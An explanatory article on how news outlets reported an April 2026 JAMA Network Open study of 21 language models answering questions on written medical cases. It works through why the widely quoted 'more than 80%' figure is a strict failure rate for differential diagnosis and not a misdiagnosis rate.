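# How the press reported the April 2026 JAMA Network Open study of chatbot diagnosis

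## The study: 21 models, 29 written cases

On 13 April 2026 the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* published a test of how well large language models (LLMs) work through medical cases. LLMs are the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Financial Times reported the same day that chatbots were "misdiagnosing" more than 80% of early cases. Outlets in many countries then repeated the story, but their figures, credits and warnings did not always agree. To judge these reports, readers need to know that the models answered select-all-that-apply questions about 29 written teaching cases and that no patients took part.

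### Why the group ran it

Rao, Esmail and colleagues conducted the study, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), at the MESH Incubator, an innovation centre inside the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham. Arya Rao, the lead author, is an MD-PhD student. Marc Succi, a physician and the corresponding author, runs the incubator and gave several interviews about the results.

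The group had already tested an early version of ChatGPT on 36 cases from the same source in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), and found it weakest at the start of a case and strongest at the end. Succi explains in Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis* that he wanted to see whether the models had become better or worse over three years, at a time when there was more talk of AI replacing doctors.

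He and his co-authors also objected to the usual way of testing medical AI. Many of the best-known results come from multiple-choice licensing exams, above all the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Researchers like these exams because they are easy to obtain and mark. Rao and colleagues argue that they misrepresent a doctor's work, which is to gather facts over time, cope with uncertainty and decide what to find out next. A model could do well on isolated questions and still be bad at one stage of that process. By contrast, *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* treats the exam as a reliable indicator of clinical reasoning as well as knowledge.

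The criticism of exams seems fair, though the new test is a lot like them. It also has fixed answer options and an answer key, but its questions follow one patient from first complaint to treatment.

### Differential and final diagnosis

Two terms are central to the press coverage, and an invented patient can illustrate them. A 62-year-old woman goes to her doctor after two weeks of getting out of breath on the stairs. She wakes at night coughing, her ankles are slightly swollen, and the doctor hears a wheeze in her chest. Heart failure would explain all of this. Asthma would explain the cough and the wheeze, and the doctor cannot yet rule out anaemia or a clot in the lung. The *differential diagnosis* is this list of conditions that could explain her symptoms, made before tests narrow it.

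The doctor then orders tests. A blood test shows a high level of a hormone that a strained heart releases, and an ultrasound shows the heart pumping weakly. The doctor now diagnoses heart failure. This is the *final diagnosis*, made once the examination and test results are in.

In TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, Succi uses the same pair of diseases to explain that the early list matters because it determines which tests the doctor orders, and so the rest of the visit. In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), he worries about needless tests and about a stroke patient who loses an hour while someone investigates the wrong possibilities. These are real problems, but a doctor who left anaemia off the woman's list and then correctly found heart failure would not have misdiagnosed her in the ordinary sense.

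### How the test worked

The study used interactive teaching cases from the website of the MSD Manual's professional edition, a medical reference published by the drug company Merck Sharp & Dohme. Independent experts write the cases, which are peer reviewed. Researchers call such written cases vignettes. The 2023 set included a 28-year-old man whose testicular lump was cancer and a 31-year-old woman whose recurrent headaches came from a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland.

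Each vignette unfolds in stages. The model reads the patient's history, symptoms and examination findings and answers questions about them, then gets more information and more questions. The questions fall into five domains, which the 2023 paper describes most fully:

- **Differential diagnosis:** which of these conditions can the doctor not yet rule out?
- **Diagnostic testing:** which tests are appropriate at this point?
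- **Final diagnosis:** what does the patient have, now that results are in?
- **Management:** which treatments or other steps should follow?
- **Miscellaneous:** general medical knowledge that the case brings up, not always specific to the patient.

A model that got the first list wrong still received the next part of the case, according to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. An early mistake therefore could not keep a model from getting facts it needed later, though it might in a clinic. The vignette supplied the same results whichever tests the model had picked, so Succi was speaking loosely when he told TechTarget that the LLM has to order its own lab tests and work from the results.

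The 21 models came from five developers:

| Developer | Models tested |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1, o1-Pro, o3-Mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Opus |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 (Flash and Pro), Gemini 2.0 (Flash), Gemini 2.5 (Pro), Gemini 3.0 (Flash and Pro) |
| xAI | Grok 3, Grok 4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 |

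All 21 models were general-purpose, as sold to the public, with no medical tuning. Succi told Medical Economics that the study tested these because patients and most doctors are far more likely to use them than a specialised system.

Because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, the team ran every case three times on every model. This produced 16,254 responses, or 258 per model per run, which is about nine questions per case. Each model received the whole conversation so far with each question.

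Nine medical students marked the models' free-text replies, matching each one to the manual's answer options and comparing those with the key. Susana Manso, a Spanish general practitioner who reviewed the paper for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), thought using students introduced some subjectivity. It probably did, a little, since only one student marked each response. But the rubric left the students little to decide, and scores barely changed between the three runs, even though different students usually marked them.

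### The summary score

For each question the team calculated accuracy, the average proportion correct, which gives credit for partly right answers. The study's primary outcome, as HealthDay (2026) correctly told its readers, was something built on top of that: the PrIME-LLM score. To get it, one marks a model's accuracy in the five domains along five evenly spaced spokes, joins the marks, and divides the area of the resulting shape by the area a perfect model would cover. If the five accuracies are a₁ to a₅, this comes to

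(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with an accuracy of 0.88 in every domain gets a PrIME-LLM score of 0.88 squared, or about 0.77. The published PrIME-LLM scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78, while overall accuracy ran from 0.81 to 0.90, and the squaring accounts for most of the difference.

Rao and colleagues designed the PrIME-LLM score to penalise models that are good in some domains and poor in others, but the penalty is small. A model that scores 0.95 in four domains and 0.50 in the fifth averages 0.86 and gets a PrIME-LLM score of 0.73, while a model that scores 0.86 in all five gets 0.74. The PrIME-LLM score spreads the 21 models out more than plain accuracy does, but ranks them in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98).

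### What the models got right and wrong

Overall accuracy was fairly high, between 0.81 and 0.90, but the models consistently did best on final diagnosis, worst on differential diagnosis and next worst on diagnostic testing. In the paper's regression, final-diagnosis questions scored 13 percentage points above the baseline and differential-diagnosis questions 8 points below it. The contrast is much larger in the failure rate, a stricter measure that gives no credit for a partly right answer. According to the abstract, as quoted by the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, that rate was above 80% for differential diagnosis in every model and below 40% for final diagnosis.

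ChatGPT had shown the same pattern in a 2023 study, scoring 60.3% on differential diagnosis and 76.9% on final diagnosis. Succi told Medical Economics that differential diagnosis had not improved much since, and that the two studies used the same set of questions. The sets cannot have been identical, because the first study had 36 cases and the second had 29. The 2023 percentages also include credit for each correct choice, so they are not comparable with the 2026 failure rates.

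Eleven of the 21 models were "reasoning-optimised", meaning built or trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. They averaged 0.76 on the PrIME-LLM score, against 0.67 for the other ten, and a reasoning model picked at random would outscore a non-reasoning one about 99% of the time. Their advantage in plain accuracy was about 4 percentage points, and it did not close the gap between the two kinds of diagnosis.

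Newer models generally beat older ones from the same developer. Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-4.5, Claude 4.5 Opus and the two Gemini 3.0 models scored highest, and many of the differences among them were not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues warn against choosing a model by its developer, because the differences between developers were not significant either. The paper puts Gemini 1.5 Flash last in its summary but Claude 3.5 Haiku last in one passage of the results.

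The researchers think LLMs do so badly at the early stage because they settle too soon on a single answer, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. That may well be true, but the failure rates can't establish it. An answer lost full credit, and so counted as a failure, if it included a wrong condition or left out a right one, so the rates don't show whether the models listed too few conditions or too many.

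### What the test leaves open

The authors call their results a baseline, and some of their choices probably held the models back. They switched off web search and gave the models no medical guidelines, calculators or other tools. They also left optional reasoning settings off, so some of the "reasoning-optimised" models presumably ran without the feature they were labelled for. A commentary on the physician Peter Attia's website points out that people who use these products can search the web, attach documents and turn on longer reasoning.

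Another limitation is that the models may have seen some of the vignettes and their answers in training, since the vignettes are on a public website. Rao and colleagues noted in 2023 that 34 of their 36 cases had been online by September 2021, which was before any of the 21 models came out. Prior exposure might have raised the scores on final diagnosis, but it is a poor explanation for the low scores on differential diagnosis, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done well there too.

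The study also did not include doctors answering the same questions under the same marking, and the authors state that they did not design it to show whether LLMs are better or worse than clinicians. It is unknown how often a good doctor would reproduce the manual's exact list.

epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks. On 143 difficult published cases, o1 included the correct diagnosis in its differential 78.3% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the failure rate above 80% found by Rao and colleagues, who required the whole list to be right and not just to include the right disease. A good score for a model alone doesn't mean that it helps doctors. The commentary on Peter Attia MD also cites a randomised trial in which access to an LLM did not meaningfully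 improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

The study involved no patients, a limit that the word "misdiagnosing" hides more than any other. The hospital group's review board exempted it because it had no human participants. Nobody typed in their own symptoms, forgot to mention a medicine or acted on what a chatbot told them. Steven Novella, the neurologist who edits Science-Based Medicine, notes that whoever writes a teaching case has already sorted the relevant facts from the rest, and he suspects LLMs would do far worse in a real clinic. Manso told Science Media Centre Spain that the design allows no conclusions about the effect on patients. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs are not ready for unsupervised use with patients. The test gives grounds for that sensible caution, but it doesn't estimate how many people a chatbot would misdiagnose.

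Finally, the models are old by the standards of the field. They date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The team finished its analysis in December 2025, and Mass General Brigham described the set as including the latest versions "at the time of submission". The weakness may persist in newer models. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a July study of blood-disease cases, the newer GPT-5.2 scored 76.3% on diagnosis and 47.3% on the differential. However, Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported in October that a Microsoft system that works through a case step by step was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That system coordinates a simulated panel of experts, the sort of added component that Rao and colleagues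 had deliberately left out.

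## What "more than 80%" counts

The "more than 80%" in the headlines is a failure rate for the differential-diagnosis questions only. Rao and colleagues counted a question as failed if the model picked any wrong option or missed any right one, whereas their accuracy measure gives partial credit for a partly right answer.

The methods section doesn't explain how partly right answers were scored, but the method was probably the same as in the team's earlier study. In 2023 Rao and colleagues gave ChatGPT a point each time it agreed with the manual about an option, such as whether a listed test suited the patient, and divided the points by the number of decisions the question required. The 2026 study must have given some kind of partial credit, because otherwise accuracy would simply be one minus the failure rate. A model that failed more than 80% of the differential questions would then have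 scored below 20% on them, and the actual scores were far higher.

### A worked example

In Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man*, for example, a case from the same collection, the differential question is which diagnoses "cannot be excluded at this time." Readers may select more than one answer but aren't told how many are right, so they have to judge each option separately.

The same question about the woman who gets out of breath on the stairs could have ten options, invented here as an example. Five are right: heart failure, asthma, anaemia, a clot in the lung and a leaking heart valve. The other five, including gout and appendicitis, are wrong. If a model picks every right condition except anaemia, and no wrong ones, it has made nine correct decisions out of ten (four conditions picked and five left out) but has still failed the question.

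Other answers to the same question would score as follows:

| The model's answer | Options judged correctly | Right conditions found | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five right conditions, nothing else | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | No |
| Four of the five, nothing else | 9 of 10 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| All five, plus gout | 9 of 10 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Heart failure only | 6 of 10 | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| Nothing at all | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | Yes |
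| Only the five wrong conditions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | Yes |

The woman turned out to have heart failure, and three of the five failing answers include it. One of those three has the complete list.

Accuracy has the opposite fault of being too generous. A model that ticks nothing gets half marks here because it gets credit for leaving gout unticked. If about half the options in a typical question are right, an accuracy of 75% is only midway between an empty answer and a perfect one. Defending the chatbots by quoting accuracy alone would oversell them.

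### How small errors add up

A simple calculation shows how a model can be right about most options and still fail most questions. Suppose that it judges each option correctly 85% of the time, and that its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one option makes a mistake on the next no more or less likely. The chance of getting all ten options right is 0.85 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

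So this model would answer about 20% of the questions perfectly and fail about 80%. If it were right 95% of the time on each option, it would still fail 40% of the questions. To fail fewer than 20%, it would need to be right about 98% of the time on each option.

This is only an illustration. The manual's questions don't all have ten options, and real errors tend to bunch together because a confusing case produces several at once. Bunching greatly affects the failure rate. A model with 85% accuracy could in principle fail just 15% of its questions, if it got those completely wrong and the rest completely right, or fail every question, if it made an error or two on each. Rao and colleagues found that some vignettes were hard for models from every developer, so their data presumably had some bunching too.

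Human exam results show the same effect. In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) re-marked old exam answers from dental students at Göttingen under 41 scoring rules. One set of questions had five or six statements each, and the students had to mark each statement true or false without knowing how many were true. On these questions, the students averaged 86% when every correct decision earned equal credit, but 51% when only a perfect answer counted. In the terms of the 2026 study, they had an accuracy of 86% and a failure rate of 49%.

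If the students' errors had been independent, an accuracy of 86% would have produced perfect answers to between 41% and 47% of the questions. The real figure was a little higher, as expected if errors bunch together, so the illustration above is probably somewhat too pessimistic.

When Kanzow and colleagues looked at questions that told students how many options to pick, the gap between the two rules was much smaller, 90% against 75%. The manual's differential questions are more like the ones that didn't give a number. These results don't show how dental students would do on the manual's cases, or how chatbots would do in dentistry. But it would be misleading to report the first result as students getting half of dentistry wrong.

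### The two stages side by side

The paper's abstract gives failure rates for the early and late stages of a case. Peter Attia MD gives approximate accuracies for both stages, with a single range covering final diagnosis and management.

| Stage | Failure rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | above 80% | about 75% |
| Final diagnosis | below 40% | about 85–95% |

Both columns describe the same answers, but the models seem to go from hopeless to decent in the first column and from fair to good in the second.

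If each of the 29 cases had one differential question, the first failure rate, above 80%, means that a model gave the exact list in fewer than six cases per run. That's a poor result, but it rests on few questions. A rate of 80% on 29 questions has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way when generalized to cases outside the set.

The paper is also slightly inconsistent about how many models had failure rates above 80%. According to the abstract, the rate exceeded 0.80 in all models, and both HealthDay and 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* repeat this. In the results section, Rao and colleagues write only that the rates were "often exceeding 0.80". This phrase may cover more than the abstract does, because the figure it refers to splits the rates by the patient's age and sex. A model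 could fail more than 80% of the differential questions overall but a smaller share of those about elderly patients, for example. The wording may also just be imprecise. Either way, outlets that wrote "all models" were not at fault, because they were following the abstract.

The regression also measures the gaps between stages. Relative to a baseline that HealthDay identifies as diagnostic testing, the coefficients were −0.08 for differential diagnosis, +0.05 for management and +0.13 for final diagnosis. This puts management 13 percentage points above differential diagnosis, and final diagnosis 21 points above it. Adding these gaps to an accuracy of 75% for differential diagnosis gives about 88% for management and 96% for final diagnosis, close to the range that Peter Attia MD reports for those two stages.

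A 21-point gap in accuracy is substantial, but it's much smaller than the failure rates make it seem. This is mainly because a final-diagnosis question normally has one right answer, while a differential question has several and the model isn't told how many. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of picking the right disease at the end of a case, and a 90% chance of being right about each of ten options at the start. It will fail 10% of the final questions and about 65% of the differential ones, even though it's equally accurate on each decision.

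The number of options in a question also affects accuracy. Under the 2023 rule, a model that picks the wrong disease from ten options gets two of the ten decisions wrong, because it selected a wrong option and left out the right one. It therefore scores 80%, or 60% if there are only five options, for an answer that a patient would call wrong. If a model named the wrong disease in 35% of cases, its accuracy on final diagnosis would be 86% with five options per question and 93% with ten.

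This would explain how the same models can have failure rates of up to 40% and accuracies around 90%. It also means that a model with 90% accuracy on final diagnosis need not have given the right diagnosis in 90% of cases. Mass General Brigham's 2026 press release gives "more than 90%" for final diagnosis, which is presumably an accuracy, alongside a failure rate for the differential. If every model had named the right disease in more than 90% of cases, there would have been little reason to write "less than 0.40" in the abstract instead of 0.10.

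The weakness in differential diagnosis is probably partly real and partly a result of the marking. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, ran three models on 36 cases from the same manual but marked them differently. On differential questions, a model's score was the share of correct conditions it found, so three out of five earned 60%. A final diagnosis earned one point or none. All three models were nearly perfect on final diagnosis and clearly weaker on the differential. GPT-4o, also one of the 21 models in the 2026 study, found 71.1% of the correct conditions in the cases used for testing.

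That makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to strict marking. But the researchers in this study gave the models the correct answers to all the earlier questions in the case, which would have raised their scores for final diagnosis. The main measure also ignored wrong picks, so a model could have scored 100% by ticking every box. Under this marking, the weakest stage was choosing tests, where GPT-4o scored 30.8%. In the JAMA Network Open study, that stage scored higher than differential diagnosis. The step chatbots are worst at therefore seems to depend partly on the marking method.

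Chai and Zomorrodi also calculated precision, the share of a model's picks that were right. Precision and the share of right conditions found together show whether a model names too few conditions or too many, which a failure rate can't show. In the worked example, the answer that left out anaemia has perfect precision but includes only 80% of the right conditions. The answer that added gout includes all the right conditions, but only five of its six picks are right. A doctor would want to know which of these opposite mistakes a chatbot tends to make.

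### The case for strict marking

Doctors could reasonably reply that nine out of ten is not good enough if the tenth is a clot in the lung. Nobody orders the test for a condition that isn't on the list, and some conditions kill within hours. Marking each option separately doesn't take this danger into account. In the example, an answer loses one point in ten for leaving out the clot, the same as for leaving out anaemia or adding gout.

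A score should reflect how dangerous an omission is, and some other tests of medical AI do this. *ClinDEF* (2025), a framework for testing LLMs on clinical reasoning, gives up to ten points for a differential diagnosis. A model gets six for naming only two conditions and missing a critical one, and eight for naming three without ranking them or properly justifying what it excluded. But it gets zero if it fails to consider the most dangerous explanation for the symptoms, such as bleeding around the brain in a patient with a headache. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), which draws on the PrIME-LLM work among other sources, marks answers from 1 to 5. For completeness, an answer gets a 2 if it omits one critical element and this materially weakens the conclusion, and a 1 if it omits several. The rubric's first example of a critical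 element is a diagnosis that a doctor must not miss. An answer that leaves out only minor points can still get a 4. Nobody has yet tested whether different markers using this rubric would agree.

These schemes penalize omissions more heavily if they could hurt someone. The failure rate in the 2026 study counts every error equally, so a model that misses the clot fails, and so does one that lists all five conditions and adds a sixth as a precaution. An extra condition can lead to tests the patient doesn't need, but few doctors would consider it as bad as a missed clot.

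*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* scores extra conditions very differently. If the reference list has five conditions, only the model's five best matches count, with half a point for a partly correct one. The model can name up to ten conditions without penalty and loses a point for each one after that. Even with this lenient scoring, GPT-5.2 did much worse on the differential than on the diagnosis, which is further evidence that the weakness is real.

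The clinical reply is a good argument for caring about incomplete lists, but it doesn't make "more than 80%" a measure of danger, because the failure rate combines dangerous omissions with trivial ones and with additions. The most important number for a patient would be how often a model left out a condition that could have killed them, and the failure rate is compatible with that number being 5% or 50%.

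### Where the PrIME-LLM formula comes from

The study's summary score, PrIME-LLM, uses accuracy rather than the failure rate, so the all-or-nothing rule doesn't affect it. But the score's geometry also makes the models look worse than their accuracy would suggest.

The chart has five spokes, 72 degrees apart, with the model's accuracy in one domain marked on each. Two neighbouring marks and the centre of the chart form a triangle. If the two accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the area of that triangle is

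½ × a₁a₂ × sin 72°

The whole shape consists of five such triangles, so its area is

½ × sin 72° × (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁)

For a perfect model, every accuracy is 1, so the bracket adds up to 5 and the area is ½ × sin 72° × 5. Dividing the first area by this one cancels the ½ and the sine, leaving the sum of the five products divided by 5, which is the PrIME-LLM score.

If a model has the same accuracy a in every domain, its PrIME-LLM score is a², so the square root of a score gives something like an ordinary mark. The lowest score, 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, corresponds to 80% accuracy in every domain, and the highest, 0.78 for Grok 4, corresponds to about 88%. Rao and colleagues present the wider spread of PrIME-LLM scores as a sign that the measure picks up differences that accuracy obscures. Most of the extra spread comes from squaring numbers in this range. Accuracies of 80%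 and 88% are 8 points apart, while their squares are about 14 points apart.

Peter Attia MD attributes the low composite scores largely to differential diagnosis, which lowered them even for the best models. The rough accuracies from the regression allow a check. A model that scores 75% on differential diagnosis, 83% on testing, 96% on final diagnosis, 88% on management and 91% on the miscellaneous questions averages about 87% and has a PrIME-LLM score of 0.75. If its differential diagnosis had been as good as the average of its other four domains, the score would have been 0.80. The weakness in differential diagnosis therefore accounts for five of the 25 points separating the model from a perfect score, and the other 20 would remain without it.

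The score also depends on the order of the spokes, because the formula multiplies each accuracy only by its two neighbours. A model with 100% in three domains and 50% in two gets 0.65 if the two weak domains are side by side and 0.60 if they're apart. If the spokes follow the order in which the paper lists the domains, the models' two weakest, differential diagnosis and testing, are neighbours, which makes their scores higher than if they were apart. The effect is tiny with accuracies as high as these, but it would matter more for anyone who followed the authors' suggestion to use the score on other tests.

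### The same team's 2023 study

In 2023 the same group, Rao and colleagues, led with accuracy instead and reported no failure rate. The 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT was 71.7% accurate overall. It lost some points by declining to give a diagnosis even though it had all the information it needed.

The hospital group Mass General Brigham announced this as good news in 2023. Its release, *ChatGPT Shows ‘Impressive’ Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, leads with 72% overall and 77% for final diagnosis. Succi estimates in the release that ChatGPT performed about as well as a new doctor in hospital training, while conceding that no real benchmarks existed. The study had not tested any such doctors. Several paragraphs down, the release describes the 60% on differential diagnosis as ChatGPT's lowest result, and Succi calls that stage "the meat and potatoes of medicine". The same weakness made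 headlines in 2026.

The models have improved on the measure that both studies share. Overall accuracy rose from 72% to between 81% and 90%, and accuracy on differential diagnosis rose from 60% to about 75%. The comparison is rough because the later study used fewer cases and different markers, and may have handled partial credit differently. Still, a gain of about 15 points is hard to reconcile with Succi's remark to Medical Economics that differential diagnosis had not improved much.

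If the team had calculated a failure rate in 2023, it would very probably have been above 80% too. With 60% accuracy and independent errors, a model would answer even a five-option question perfectly only about 8% of the time. The newer models did better, but the headline of the 2023 announcement and the headlines of April 2026 used different kinds of numbers, so someone who compared them could easily conclude that chatbots had become worse at medicine.

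## 13 April: the press release and the Financial Times report

Besides the paper, reporters who covered the study on 13 April could draw on three short texts: the summary box above the article, a press release from the hospital group, and a Spanish doctor's comments for a press service. None of the three texts contains the word "misdiagnose". The Financial Times seems to have introduced it, though the press release had already made the results look more dramatic than they were.

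### The summary box and the first expert comments

The paper opens with a box of three statements, headed Question, Findings and Meaning. In it, Rao and colleagues name the highest- and lowest-scoring models, report that differential diagnosis was the weakest stage, and warn against relying on LLMs for unsupervised decisions about patients. The box has no percentages, so anyone who wanted a number had to take it from the abstract, which gives failure rates for both stages, or from the release.

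Science Media Centre Spain, which collects experts' comments on new research for journalists, posted its page at 17:00 Spanish time, or 11 a.m. in Boston. Its expert was Susana Manso, the general practitioner who thought using students as markers made the scores somewhat subjective. Her comments cover the paper's methods in detail, so she had presumably read it before publication.

Manso called the study robust and well designed. She liked the number of models, the 16,000 responses and the PrIME-LLM score, though she noted the score is new and still needs wider validation. She also thought testing the models without outside tools could underestimate how well they would perform in a real setting.

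She described the results without percentages too, saying that the models do reasonably well on final diagnosis and treatment but fail significantly at drawing up the differential diagnosis. Her summary was fair, and the 80% headline could not have come from it.

Manso went further than the study allows in two places. She listed hallucinations (invented facts) and poorly justified conclusions among the weaknesses the study highlights, but the students only recorded which answer options a reply matched. She also wrote that the study shows that success on closed-ended questions need not mean sound clinical reasoning, but it can't show that because the manual's questions are also closed-ended.

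She advised the public that LLMs can help explain medical information but can't replace a doctor, especially at the initial diagnosis, and that anyone with a health problem should see a professional. This advice would be sensible whatever the failure rate.

There may also have been an editorial. HealthDay's 16 April item ended with a link labelled "Editorial" but gave no title or author. The hospital's release and the Spanish page don't mention one, so any editorial probably had little influence on the first day's reports.

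### The release: 90% right, 80% wrong

Mass General Brigham's release had a cautious headline about AI's lack of clinical reasoning, which gave no success or failure rate. The second paragraph states that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis "more than 90% of the time" when they had all the relevant information. Five paragraphs later, the release states that all of them "failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time". Reporters soon put the two figures together, and TechTarget's story gives both in one sentence.

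Together, the figures suggest that every model went from less than 20% right at the start of a case to more than 90% right at the end, a jump of at least 70 percentage points. The paper doesn't show a jump of that size for every model on any single measure. If only perfect answers count, the failure rates in the abstract imply a jump of at least 40 points, from less than 20% to more than 60%. With partial credit, the average gap is about 21 points.

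The 80% is clearly the strict failure rate. The 90% is harder to trace, because Rao and colleagues never state in the paper that all the models scored above 90%. They write that the models "usually" answered the final-diagnosis questions successfully, and that accuracy on them was high.

Perhaps the press office used accuracy, which gives partial credit. In the paper's regression, accuracy on final diagnosis was about 9 points above the average of the five kinds of question. The least accurate model scored 81% overall, so if it followed the usual pattern, it would have scored about 90% on final diagnosis. The release's claim would then be about right for average scores, but almost anyone would read it as the share of cases in which a model named the right disease.

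Alternatively, someone may have applied the best models' result to all of them. *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports failure rates for final diagnosis below 40% for every model and as low as 9% for the best performers. The 9% presumably comes from the paper's supplementary tables, and means that the best models gave a fully correct final diagnosis 91% of the time. The forum post *LLMs fail in 8 out of 10 early differential diagnosis cases* (supersquirrel, 2026) copies a passage from the technology news site The Register that also gives 91% for "leading models".

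If this is what happened, the release needed only a small correction. The best models did score "more than 90%" on the same strict measure as the 80% failure rate, and the jump is more than 70 points. The release was wrong to say that "all tested LLMs" did this well, since a weaker model could have failed more than a third of the final-diagnosis questions.

Both explanations fit the published numbers. In either case, the release erred in the chatbots' favour by overstating how often the weaker models named the right disease. The error could do harm, because a patient with test results might conclude that any chatbot would read them correctly nine times out of ten.

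### Other claims in the release

The release gives the PrIME-LLM scores as percentages, with Grok 4 and GPT-5 highest at 78% and Gemini 1.5 Flash lowest at 64%. Each score is a share of a chart's area, but most readers would take 78% to mean that the top models got 78% of their answers right. The highest overall accuracy was 90%, but the release leaves out overall accuracy. TechTarget repeated the 78% as a score for "overall performance".

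Mass General Brigham also reported that most of the LLMs became more accurate when they had laboratory results and images as well as text. Rao and colleagues made a narrower comparison, between how the 18 models that can read images did on questions with a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a heart tracing, and on questions without one. Seven did significantly better on the picture questions, and the other 11 showed no significant difference. Rao and colleagues describe the gains as "limited and inconsistent".

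Because these were different questions, even the seven positive results don't show that adding a picture to a case helps. The paper also doesn't compare the same questions with and without laboratory results. HealthDay similarly reported that images helped most models, so this overstatement may have started in the abstract.

The claim about images fits the simple explanation that chatbots fail because they lack information and improve as they get more. The first of the release's "key takeaways" is that chatbots underperform at differential diagnosis "when information is lacking", and Rao said much the same in her quote. The failures did happen when information was lacking, but it is doubtful that this was the cause.

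To answer a differential question, the model only has to list the diagnoses a doctor can't rule out on the facts so far, and it already has those facts. Missing test results make it harder to name the disease, but the early questions didn't require the model to name it.

### What the Financial Times reported

The evidence for what the Financial Times article contained is second-hand. It comes mainly from a summary published the same day on AI Directory, a website that lists AI products. The summary cites the Financial Times as its source.

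The summary suggests that the article was careful. According to AI Directory, the researchers counted a response as a failure when it was "not fully correct", which is the paper's definition. The summary also gives the failure rate of under 40% for final diagnosis. The hospital's press release includes neither detail. The summary limits the figure of more than 90% to "the best performers", which is more accurate than the release.

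The summary includes responses from AI companies that are in neither the paper nor the release, so those almost certainly came from the Financial Times. The other details probably did too, although whoever wrote the summary could have found them in the paper. If they did come from the Financial Times, people who read past the headline learned what counted as a failure and how much better the models did at the end of a case.

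The summary doesn't mention that the same models scored about 75% on the differential questions when partly right answers counted. AI Directory ends it by likening the chatbots' task to guessing a whole film from its first ten seconds, which is a poor comparison because the models didn't have to guess how the case would end. The task was closer to listing the films that the opening scene could belong to.

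Peter Attia MD has a better analogy, in which a contestant in a cooking competition tastes tomato, basil, mozzarella and bread, and answers "pizza". That may be right, but a skilled chef would also think of bruschetta, flatbread and chicken parmesan. In this analogy, the models were fairly good at naming a likely diagnosis but bad at listing the alternatives. This assumes that their lists were too short, which the failure rates can't confirm.

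### How the companies responded

According to AI Directory's summary, Anthropic and Google said their tools encourage users to consult professionals. The summary cites OpenAI's usage policy, under which people should not use its services for medical advice that requires a licence unless a professional is involved. It includes no response from xAI or DeepSeek.

In these responses, the companies address how people should use chatbots but don't dispute the study's result. They could have objected that a single extra condition counted as a failure, or that the researchers had left the optional reasoning settings off. The summary includes neither objection, though the companies may have raised them with the Financial Times.

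They also don't quite answer the researchers' complaint, which was about marketing. Rao and colleagues write that companies now promote LLMs for use with patients, and cite OpenAI, which announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic, which announced its healthcare products four days later. A company can tell users to see a doctor and still advertise its product in a way that makes them less likely to see one. The test results have no bearing on whether these companies do that.

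### "Misdiagnose in over 80% of early medical cases"

The claim most people remember is that AI chatbots "misdiagnose in over 80% of early medical cases". The Indian news app Inshorts used these exact words in the headline of a short item the next day (Kumar, 2026), and an article published the same day in the Indian newspaper Business Standard used almost the same wording (Rai, 2026).

The two writers can't have found the verb in the release, so they probably got it from the same source, most likely the Financial Times. AI Directory's summary doesn't use the word, which would make sense if it appeared only in the headline. At most newspapers, editors write the headlines, not reporters.

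The "chatbots" part of the phrase is fair, because the word is ordinary shorthand for LLMs and the hospital's release uses it too. The team used a chat website for only three of the 21 models (o1, o1-Pro and o3-Mini). They reached the others through an API, which lets software send text to a model, and began each case with an instruction defining the clinical task. Members of the public wouldn't normally do that, but the difference is too small to matter in a headline.

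"Over 80%" is also correct, since the abstract gives a failure rate above 0.80 for every model. Becker's Hospital Review adds that the rate reached 100% for some models in certain scenarios.

The word "misdiagnose" is wrong. Misdiagnosing people means telling them they have a disease they don't have, or missing the one they do. A chatbot would have failed the question by leaving anaemia off the breathless woman's list or by adding gout to it, but neither mistake is a misdiagnosis.

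The study did ask for a final diagnosis, and on that question a model could misdiagnose the patient. The failure rate there was below 40%, and 9% for the best models. A headline saying that chatbots misdiagnose up to 40% of textbook cases would have been roughly accurate and still alarming.

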